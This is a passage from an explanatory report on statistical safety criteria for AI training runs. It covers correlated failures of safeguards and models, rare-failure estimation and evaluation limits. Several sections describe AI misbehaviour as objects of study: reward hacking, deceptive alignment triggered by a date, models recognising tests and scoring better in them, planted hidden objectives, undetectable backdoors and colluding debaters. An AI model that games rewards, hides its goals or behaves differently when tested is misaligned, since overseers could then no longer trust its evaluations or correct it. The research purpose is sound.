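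The effective number measures how precisely the runs estimate a mean. It doesn't directly measure coverage, which depends on how bad runs arise. If a bad base model pushes every model built on it over the limit, 60 clean models count as only three clean pretraining runs. A recipe in which 5% of pretraining runs are bad would pass such a test 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), whereas the 59-run rule is supposed to pass it only 5% of the time. If bad runs came from post-training alone, the 60 models would be nearly independent trials and the 95% claim would hold. We can't tell from 60 clean results which of these is true, so the safe claim about new training runs is the weaker one, based on three pretraining runs.

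The table compares five ways to obtain 60 models. The last column assumes that bad runs come from the base model.

| Base models | Post-training runs on each | Effective number of runs for the mean ($\rho$ = 0.63) | Coverage shown by 60 clean results, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.6 | 37% |
| 10 | 6 | 14.5 | 74% |
| 20 | 3 | 26.5 | 86% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 95% |

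If pretraining costs about 25 times as much as post-training, as it did for Chang and colleagues, a developer with a fixed budget gets the most precise estimate of the mean from about four post-training runs per base model. For coverage, the developer should instead spend as much of the budget as possible on new base models.

Even separate pretraining runs may share a cluster, a software version and an automatic judge, so their results can be correlated. If every pair of runs has the same correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many runs there are. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs give a mean no more precise than ten independent runs would.

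### Two safeguards against one failure

Developers often rely on several safeguards, such as refusal training in the model and a separate filter on its answers. If each misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, both miss 1%. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance $P$ that both fail can lie anywhere within

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate failure probabilities. Here the range is 0% to 10%. At the lower end, each safeguard catches everything the other misses. At the upper end, they miss exactly the same attacks, and the second one adds nothing.

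Reliability engineers often choose a value inside this range with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from a common cause that defeats all the safeguards together, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability $p$,

$$P \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^2$$

With $p$ = 10% and $\beta$ = 0.2, this gives 2% + 0.64%, or about 2.6%. Most of that, the 2%, comes from the common cause, which further safeguards cannot reduce.

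*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the techniques are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The beta-factor model covers the cases between these two extremes.

| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with $\beta$ = 0.2 | All fail, worst case |
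|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% | 10% |

With ten safeguards, a modest common cause ($\beta = 0.2$) raises the probability that all of them fail from one in ten billion to one in fifty. With two safeguards, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the probability that both fail to 1.8%, which is better than adding eight more safeguards. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for AI safeguards in general, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

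Safeguards can also fail together without a single identifiable cause, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that half of all attacks get past each of two safeguards 2% of the time, and the other half 18%. Each safeguard still fails on 10% of attacks overall. Even if the two fail independently on any given attack, the chance that both fail is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 1.6%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. An attacker who finds the attacks that are harder to stop will use only those, so a joint failure rate measured on a random mix of attacks understates the risk from a determined attacker.

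### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Software engineers once hoped that developing the versions separately would make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

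Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

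Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is false in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they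 work independently.

The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson claimed that a system that uses voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that voting is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they called some of the critics' statements inaccurate.

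Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because language models have made it easy to write many versions. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence when failure rates are very low. To show at 95% confidence that two safeguards fail together at most once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a joint failure. Testing the pair as a single safeguard would take just as many trials, so independence reduces the testing needed only if the tester assumes it without proof.

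### What different models have in common

Language models offer a more direct comparison, because researchers can control what two models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors to get high scores for poor answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Using several reward models together might prevent this if they make different errors.

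Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from different seeds at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and fine-tuned each with five further seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one was used to pick the best of several answers, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers much lower than those from the same pretraining run did. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to share the error that had led to the choice.

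The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models at a time to choose summaries. They measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% for five that differed in their pretraining seed. Compared with using a single model, varying the fine-tuning seed removed about 14% of the losses, and varying the pretraining seed removed about 32%.

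New seeds did not help with errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. When the language model trained against the combined score for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. With the summarisation reward, summaries doubled in length. The reward models had all learned from the same preference data, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they all extrapolated in the same wrong direction outside that data. The experiments used models that are now old and small, but the larger reward models tested showed the same gap between shared and separate pretraining.

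A shared starting point can also let one model pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

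*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Later experiments found weaker transfer when the base models differed. In the 2026 paper's own test with a Qwen teacher, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a student from the Llama family did so in a few percent. Each figure comes from a single seed.

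In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and data order separately in small models. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When students shared a base model with the teacher, 97% met this criterion, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% met it, and the median increase was 0.8 points. But a shared base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated.

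The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with all weights updated, in a much smaller model. These experiments concern harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they are weak evidence about refusal. Still, they give developers a reason to be careful when one model writes or scores another's training data, especially if both come from the same base model.

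Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those factors, so better models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

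Two models in the data, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A company that buys a model and a safety filter from different suppliers could therefore end up with two nearly identical models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 568 predictions. By the formula for the effective number, the three count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But an unexpected event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation probably comes from the questions rather than the models.

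### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

Dung and Mai extend the question from models to the techniques meant to make them safe. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The failure modes include sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share human goals, and models that behave well in training but generalise dangerously.

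Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, but they share most of their failure modes. All three could fail after a large jump in capability or if the model is deceptive, and all three rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Combining them may therefore add much less protection than combining three techniques that fail independently.

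Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques that differ more, debate and representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is pretending, although the debaters might collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't affect it, but it might fail on a model that started pretending early in training. Both could still fail if the model generalises dangerously from its safety training. In their analysis, Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, is the only one of the seven techniques that avoids this problem. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a strong reason not to use them.

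These are judgments based on the literature, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They identify conditions under which techniques could fail together but don't estimate how likely those conditions are, so their analysis doesn't provide a value for $\beta$.

### Reducing dependence

Fresh pretraining runs remove the dependence that comes from a shared base model, but they still share the training data, the safety examples and the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from separate pretraining runs can still make the same error. The developer also has to check that the runs really differ. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for some PolyPythias models after discovering that these had been initialized with the same seed, although they were released as having different starting weights.

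A company could also use jailbreak results to check whether two products share a base model. Chang and colleagues used a model's profile of non-refusal rates to find the other model with the same base among 75 candidates. They succeeded every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. However, they tested the method only on models that had received the same kind of post-training.

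Changing the training data as well as the pretraining run seems to make surprisingly little difference, at least for jailbreaks. The prompts that worked best on one of Chang and colleagues' models worked 92% as often on a model with a different data recipe, compared with 93% for a new pretraining run of the same recipe. All these models had the same architecture and post-training method, and the strongest attacks may exploit something that most language models have in common. Varied data should help more against a fault in one particular dataset.

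Separate tests protect against measurement errors. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their larger reward model might share errors with the smaller ones, because it had learned from the same preference data. They therefore repeated the comparison using a different language model that had not learned from those data, and they found more reward hacking than the larger reward model had shown. But the second judge was still a language model, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. People who write tests separately can also share misconceptions, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, and may start from the same published list of attacks.

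Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers do not leave diversity to chance. They look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. For AI safeguards, this could mean choosing a less reliable safeguard that works on a different principle. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails 20% of the time but independently gives a joint failure rate of 2%. Adding one that also fails 10% of the time, but with a $\beta$ of 0.2, gives 2.6%.

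Testers can partly check whether two safeguards are independent by counting the attacks that get past both. Suppose a tester runs both on the same 1,000 attacks, and each misses 100. If the safeguards are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both, and chance would rarely produce more than 16. If 26 get past both, the developer should use the measured joint rate of 2.6% instead of the 1% expected under independence, and can examine those 26 attacks to find out what the safeguards have in common.

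## When variation cannot be measured

Counting the attacks that get past both safeguards works only if enough attacks get past both. The other methods so far need either repeated runs or observed failures. A developer may have neither for one of four reasons, and each reason calls for a different response.

| What prevents measurement | Example | What a developer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Runs cost too much to repeat | A single pretraining run of a very large model | Measure the spread in small models and extrapolate |
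| Failures are too rare to observe | A failure once in ten million conversations | Make failures more frequent in the test and correct for it |
| Tests do not reveal the property | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test | Examine the weights and the training data |
| The recipe keeps changing | New data and methods for every model | Record how far earlier predictions missed |

A larger budget would solve the problem of expensive runs, and more test conversations would help with rare failures. Neither helps if the model behaves differently when tested, because repeating the test would only measure its test behavior more precisely.

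### Runs too expensive to repeat

A developer who can afford only one full-size run can still train many small models with a scaled-down version of the recipe, measure the spread at each size and extrapolate to full size. Suppose ten runs at each of three sizes (100 million, 300 million and one billion parameters) give standard deviations of 4, 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points in the attack success rate. These figures fit a power law in which the standard deviation falls by about 37% for each tenfold increase in size, so it would be about 1 point at 100 billion parameters. If the mean stayed at 10%, the limit of 20% would then be ten standard deviations away.

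That prediction is much less certain than it looks. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about 25%, and extrapolating the line to models 100 times larger increases the error. Even if the power law is exactly right, the 95% interval for the standard deviation at 100 billion parameters runs from about 0.2 points to more than 5. With a standard deviation of 5 points, 2.3% of runs would exceed the limit, so the recipe would meet a 95% coverage requirement but not a 99% one.

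The experiments on model size also give little reason to expect a smooth trend. Van der Wal and colleagues found both of their outlying runs at their largest model size, so a developer who had stopped at the next size down would have seen no outliers in 40 runs. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, the three-layer models' scores gave no sign that six-layer models would split into two clusters. Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic, since the split in their half-billion-parameter language model had disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters.

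Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a threshold. Suppose training can arrive at a simple solution $u$ or at a more complex solution $v$ that predicts the data better. In the theory they use, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution after $n$ training examples is approximately

$$(\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\ln n \;-\; n\,(\ell_u - \ell_v)$$

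where $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity and $\ell$ is its average loss. The advantage of simplicity grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while the advantage of accuracy grows with $n$ itself. With invented differences of 10 in complexity and 0.01 in loss, the simple solution is overwhelmingly likely at 1,000 examples. The preference switches at about 9,100, and at 10,000 the complex solution is favoured by about 2,700 to one. Small runs on little data would therefore agree closely with one another and still be wrong about the large run. The formula describes an idealised form of statistical inference, though, and actual training may not follow it.

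A developer can test an extrapolation by leaving out the largest size it can afford to train repeatedly, predicting the spread at that size from the smaller ones, and comparing the prediction with the measured spread. The full-size run is a further but weak check. If the prediction was a mean of 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point, a result of 14% would refute it, but a result of 10.5% would be consistent with a standard deviation of either 1 or 5 points. It also helps to extrapolate as little as possible. If the developer can repeat post-training at full size, it needs small runs only to estimate the spread between base models.

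None of these checks helps with a failure that requires an ability the small models lack. A small model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave differently in the two, so even a hundred small runs would not show whether a larger model would do so.

### Failures too rare to observe

The rule for clean training runs applies to conversations too. If a model fails in a share $p$ of them, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent conversations is roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. With 95% confidence, a clean test therefore shows only that

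$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of ten thousand conversations with no failures bounds the failure rate at about one in 3,300. A product with ten million conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 failures a day. To bound the rate at one in ten million, the tester would need 30 million conversations with no failures, all drawn from the same mix as real use.

A test this coarse also hides the variation between runs. Suppose the model from one run fails once in a million conversations and the model from another fails once in 10,000. If each goes through 10,000 test conversations, there is a 36% chance that neither shows a failure, even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 100. Finding no failures in either model therefore doesn't show that their failure rates are similar.

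Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test of one answer per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. Some models also changed rank as the number of samples grew. A criterion therefore has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets.

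Results of this kind depend heavily on the automatic judge. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified, less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change:

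$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the modified model gives it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the modified model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is on average 5,000 times less likely to give those answers. Then 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that they estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall.

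The method works only if the modified model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a failure that the modified model rarely shows, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

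Researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extend risk estimates from single requests to a whole deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, fits a curve to the most dangerous queries and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates similarly and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on held-out queries. Such a forecast assumes that future queries resemble past ones, which is false when an attacker uses a new method. It also assumes that the test set already reaches into the extreme tail, which may be false for a failure with a separate cause.

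*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability that a model's response exceeds a severity threshold, without access to the model's weights. The method starts with a random set of prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each step keeps the worst tenth and, after three steps, 20% of the prompts produce responses above the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Some estimates needed as few as 200 queries.

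Eshra and colleagues tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers, which are costly rather than dangerous. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution that a second language model helps to define, and changing that model changed the results substantially. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in use. They note that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment, by contrast, uses realistic conversations but loses precision when failures are very rare.

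### Estimating tail risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the problem in terms of a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a detector $C$ that flags catastrophic outputs. The task is to estimate the probability that $C$ flags $M(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from $D$. The center proposes estimating this probability from the structure of the network.

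The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold together, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then $10^{-18}$. Ordinary sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to estimate this probability, but three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

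This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they had a common cause, all three could occur together as often as once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. The researchers want an algorithm that takes in an explanation of the network's structure, including any dependence between the conditions, and calculates the probability from that. They conjecture that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation, and they call this the matching sampling principle.

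The first experiments, reported in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small language models with one to four layers and treated the choice of one particular word as the catastrophe. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 passes through the model. Importance sampling beat the best method based on the model's internals, which in turn beat plain sampling (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

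The group then turned to a simpler problem, untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the means and correlations of the network's internal values, along with further terms for departures from a bell curve.

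For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, some versions of this method were over 100 times more efficient than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

The gap between these networks and a language model is still very large. The method relies on random weights, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it must work on trained networks to be of practical use. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

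Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, the largest trained network that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they still cannot estimate its accuracy by analysis as efficiently as by sampling.

Success would also not remove the need to compare runs. The 2026 algorithm estimates one network's failure rate from its weights, so it would support a unit criterion, but a process criterion would still require several trained networks. The researchers hope to build up the explanation of a network during training at about the same cost as the training itself, which would roughly double the cost of every run.

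Testers also have to choose which inputs to consider. At Hilton's talk, a listener asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about the probability on a more hostile one. Hilton replied that a tester still has to imagine plausible situations but no longer has to get every detail right. For example, a tester who cannot write a convincing news article from 2032 could randomise the names and events in it, so that some versions convince the model. The tester would still miss a failure that occurs only under conditions nobody thought to include.

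### Properties that tests do not reveal

The article from 2032 comes from Hilton's example of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. The imagined model checks every input for signs of the current year and behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032, when it does something else. Every test before that date gives a good result, which is accurate for the conditions of the test.

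Underspecification can also hide differences between training runs from ordinary tests, even without deliberate concealment. For that reason, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue in their position paper that such tests cannot give sufficient assurance for widely used general-purpose systems.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting those models' errors. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and training data, and they identified the goal. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

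The result is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and the training data, but less so for outside testers, who often have neither. The experiment also involved only one model with one planted goal, and a goal that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data. An audit takes skilled people several days, so nobody is likely to repeat it on 59 runs to find out how often a training recipe produces such a goal.

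A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant one that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. For certain simple types of network, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights and the training data.

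The proof rules out any general guarantee that enough testing will find every defect. It concerns sabotage, though, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable defects. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for networks chosen by an adversary will require access to the selection process. This is a reason for a safety criterion to require records of who controlled the training run as well as tests of the finished model.

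It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though recognition alone does not prove that it does.

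Test recognition can also make different runs look alike. Suppose run $i$ recognises a share $r$ of the test prompts and has an attack success rate of $a$ on those prompts. On prompts it does not recognise, it behaves as it would in deployment, with a rate of $d_i$. The measured rate is

$$X_i = r\,a + (1 - r)\,d_i$$

If $r$ and $a$ are the same for every run, the standard deviation of the measured rates is only $(1-r)$ times that of the deployed rates. One reason to expect $a$ to vary little is that training and selection push every run towards good behaviour much more strongly in situations that look like tests than elsewhere.

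In an invented example, three training runs produce models with rates of 5%, 10% and 40% in deployment. Each model recognises 90% of the test prompts as tests and has a rate of 2% on those, so the measured rates are 2.3%, 2.8% and 5.8%. With the tolerance factor of 7.66 for three runs, the upper tolerance limit is about 18%. The recipe therefore meets a criterion of at most 20%, although one of its three models has a rate of 40% in deployment. The strict allowance for small samples gives no protection here, because it corrects only for chance variation and this error is systematic.

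The ranking of runs can also be wrong. If the run with a deployed rate of 40% recognised 99% of the prompts, its measured rate would be about 2.4%, and it would look safer than the run at 10%. A developer who released the checkpoint with the best score might be selecting for test recognition.

The Alignment Research Center argues that estimating tail risk could help here. Even a very good deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour during tests would be tiny but higher than an honest model's. A rough estimate would be enough, since it would only have to show that the model sometimes acts harmfully on purpose. For the reasons above, nobody can yet make such an estimate for a language model.

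### Recipes that keep changing

A developer may have trained ten large models without repeating a run, because each model differed in data, size or post-training method. The spread among them reflects both chance and deliberate improvement.

Chang and colleagues' figures for the spread between and within data recipes give a sense of how much variation a change of data might add. If the next recipe were chosen at random from a similar collection, the combined standard deviation would be √(3.5² + 3.44²), or 4.9 points. In the running example, about one run in 50 would then exceed the limit, compared with one in 550 when the recipe stays the same. But developers do not choose recipes at random, and these recipes differed only in their pretraining data. A new training method could have a much larger effect.

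A more direct approach is to predict each new model's rate before training it and record the errors. If the models are comparable, the fifth error has a 20% chance of being larger than all of the first four. This approach tests the developer's forecasting, so the recipe can change between models. Its weakness is that it assumes the models are comparable. For example, accurate predictions for four ordinary chatbots are poor evidence that the prediction will be accurate for the first model that works unsupervised for days.

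Developers can also test one change at a time, as Chang and colleagues did when they altered how they split the computation across processors. A criterion could require such a test for every change and list the changes that mean earlier evidence no longer counts, such as a new kind of post-training. Testing changes individually will miss harms that arise only when two changes are combined. If the list is long, nearly every new model will start without any evidence.

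### What a criterion can still require

The usual response to unmeasured variation is to require a safety margin between the measured value and the limit. The size of the margin should be based on how much past tests underestimated the actual values. Suppose that for five earlier models, attack success rates in actual use were 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 points higher than in the release tests. A simple rule is to use the largest gap as the margin, so a model must score 14% or less to meet a limit of 20%. If the models are comparable, there is still a one in six chance that the next gap will be larger. To cover 95% of future gaps with 95% confidence, the tolerance formula gives a margin of 3 + 4.20 × 2, or 11.4 points. The measured rate could then be at most 8.6%, and a model at the recipe's average of 10% would fail.

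Both rules account only for gaps that someone has discovered. In the test recognition example, the worst model had a measured rate of 5.8% and a deployed rate of 40%, so the gap was larger than the limit itself. Without data on such gaps, any margin is a guess, and it may make the test seem more credible than it is. Byrnes's demand for an understanding of the system is hardest to avoid here, because setting the margin requires knowing what could go wrong.

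Another option is to state the uncertainty openly with a probability box. This replaces a single distribution with an upper and a lower curve, between which the true one must lie:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le F(x) \le \overline{F}(x)$$

$F(x)$ is the share of runs with an attack success rate of $x$ or less. Suppose a developer knows only that the mean is between 9% and 12% and the standard deviation is between 1 and 5 points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the share of runs within the 20% limit, $F(20\%)$, is between 94.5% and almost 100%. Because the lower bound is just under 95%, the developer cannot establish 95% coverage.

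If the developer does not know the shape of the distribution either, a result called Cantelli's inequality still applies. For runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean that lies $t$ below the limit, the share above the limit is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

In the worst case within the box, up to 25 / (25 + 64), or 28%, of runs could exceed the limit, so the guaranteed coverage falls to 72%. If the developer could establish a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 points, at most 4 / (4 + 100), or 3.8%, of runs could exceed the limit. That would satisfy a 95% requirement for a distribution of any shape, including one with two peaks.

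A cautious criterion accepts a recipe only if the whole box meets the requirement. But the box depends on someone's judgement that the standard deviation cannot exceed 5 points, and it will be wrong if that judgement is wrong. For a property that tests do not reveal, the only justified box runs from 0% to 100%. Every recipe would then fail, and the criterion could not be used to tell careful developers from careless ones.

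A criterion can also set a limit on a proxy, a measurable quantity that predicts the one of interest. Suppose that across past runs the deployed attack success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8 with a proxy. Predicting the rate from the proxy then leaves an error with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a run with a predicted rate of 20 − 1.645 × 3, or about 15%, has a 95% chance of meeting the 20% limit on attack success.

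The developer has to validate the proxy on runs where someone measured the real property, including some that failed. A plausible proxy may be useless, as training loss was for detecting the two clusters in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. For hidden goals, the only available examples are models in which researchers planted the goal, like that of Marks and colleagues. Even a valid proxy may stop working once developers optimize for it. Eisenstein and colleagues' language models learned to raise their reward scores without improving their answers, and a developer who adjusts a recipe until it passes the proxy test may accidentally improve the proxy without improving the real property. Using the proxy only for the final decision reduces this risk but gives up a useful signal during development.

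Limits on access and use are the safeguards that depend least on unmeasured variation. Blocking access to a payment system, for example, does not rely on the model's behaviour, and a cap on use limits the number of failures whatever the failure rate. Suppose a model has passed 100,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, so that its failure rate is at most about one in 33,000. At ten million conversations a month, that rate could still mean about 300 failures a month. With a cap of 1,000 conversations a month, the expected number is at most 0.03, and even if the test was worthless there can be no more than 1,000. The developer can raise the cap as the model accumulates use without failures, provided that someone would notice a failure.

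Such limits block legitimate uses, and they also depend on the barrier working. A model without access to payments can still persuade a person to make one, or write software that someone else connects to a bank. Safety then depends on an unknown property of the barrier and the people around it instead of an unknown property of the model. This is usually an improvement when the barrier is simple enough to test, but the criterion then has to cover the barrier too.

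## What regulators and developers require of a new run

Existing rules differ in whether they apply to one checkpoint or to everything the recipe can produce, which source of variation they account for, and what obliges the developer to test again. None of the rules below requires a stated share of training runs to meet a limit at a stated confidence, although some come closer than others and there are good reasons for a few not to require it.

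### Stability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking about repeated training runs. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The developer trains the model before approval and then freezes it, so a single checkpoint goes into service.

EASA has separate objectives for two kinds of stability. A trained model $f$ is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output:

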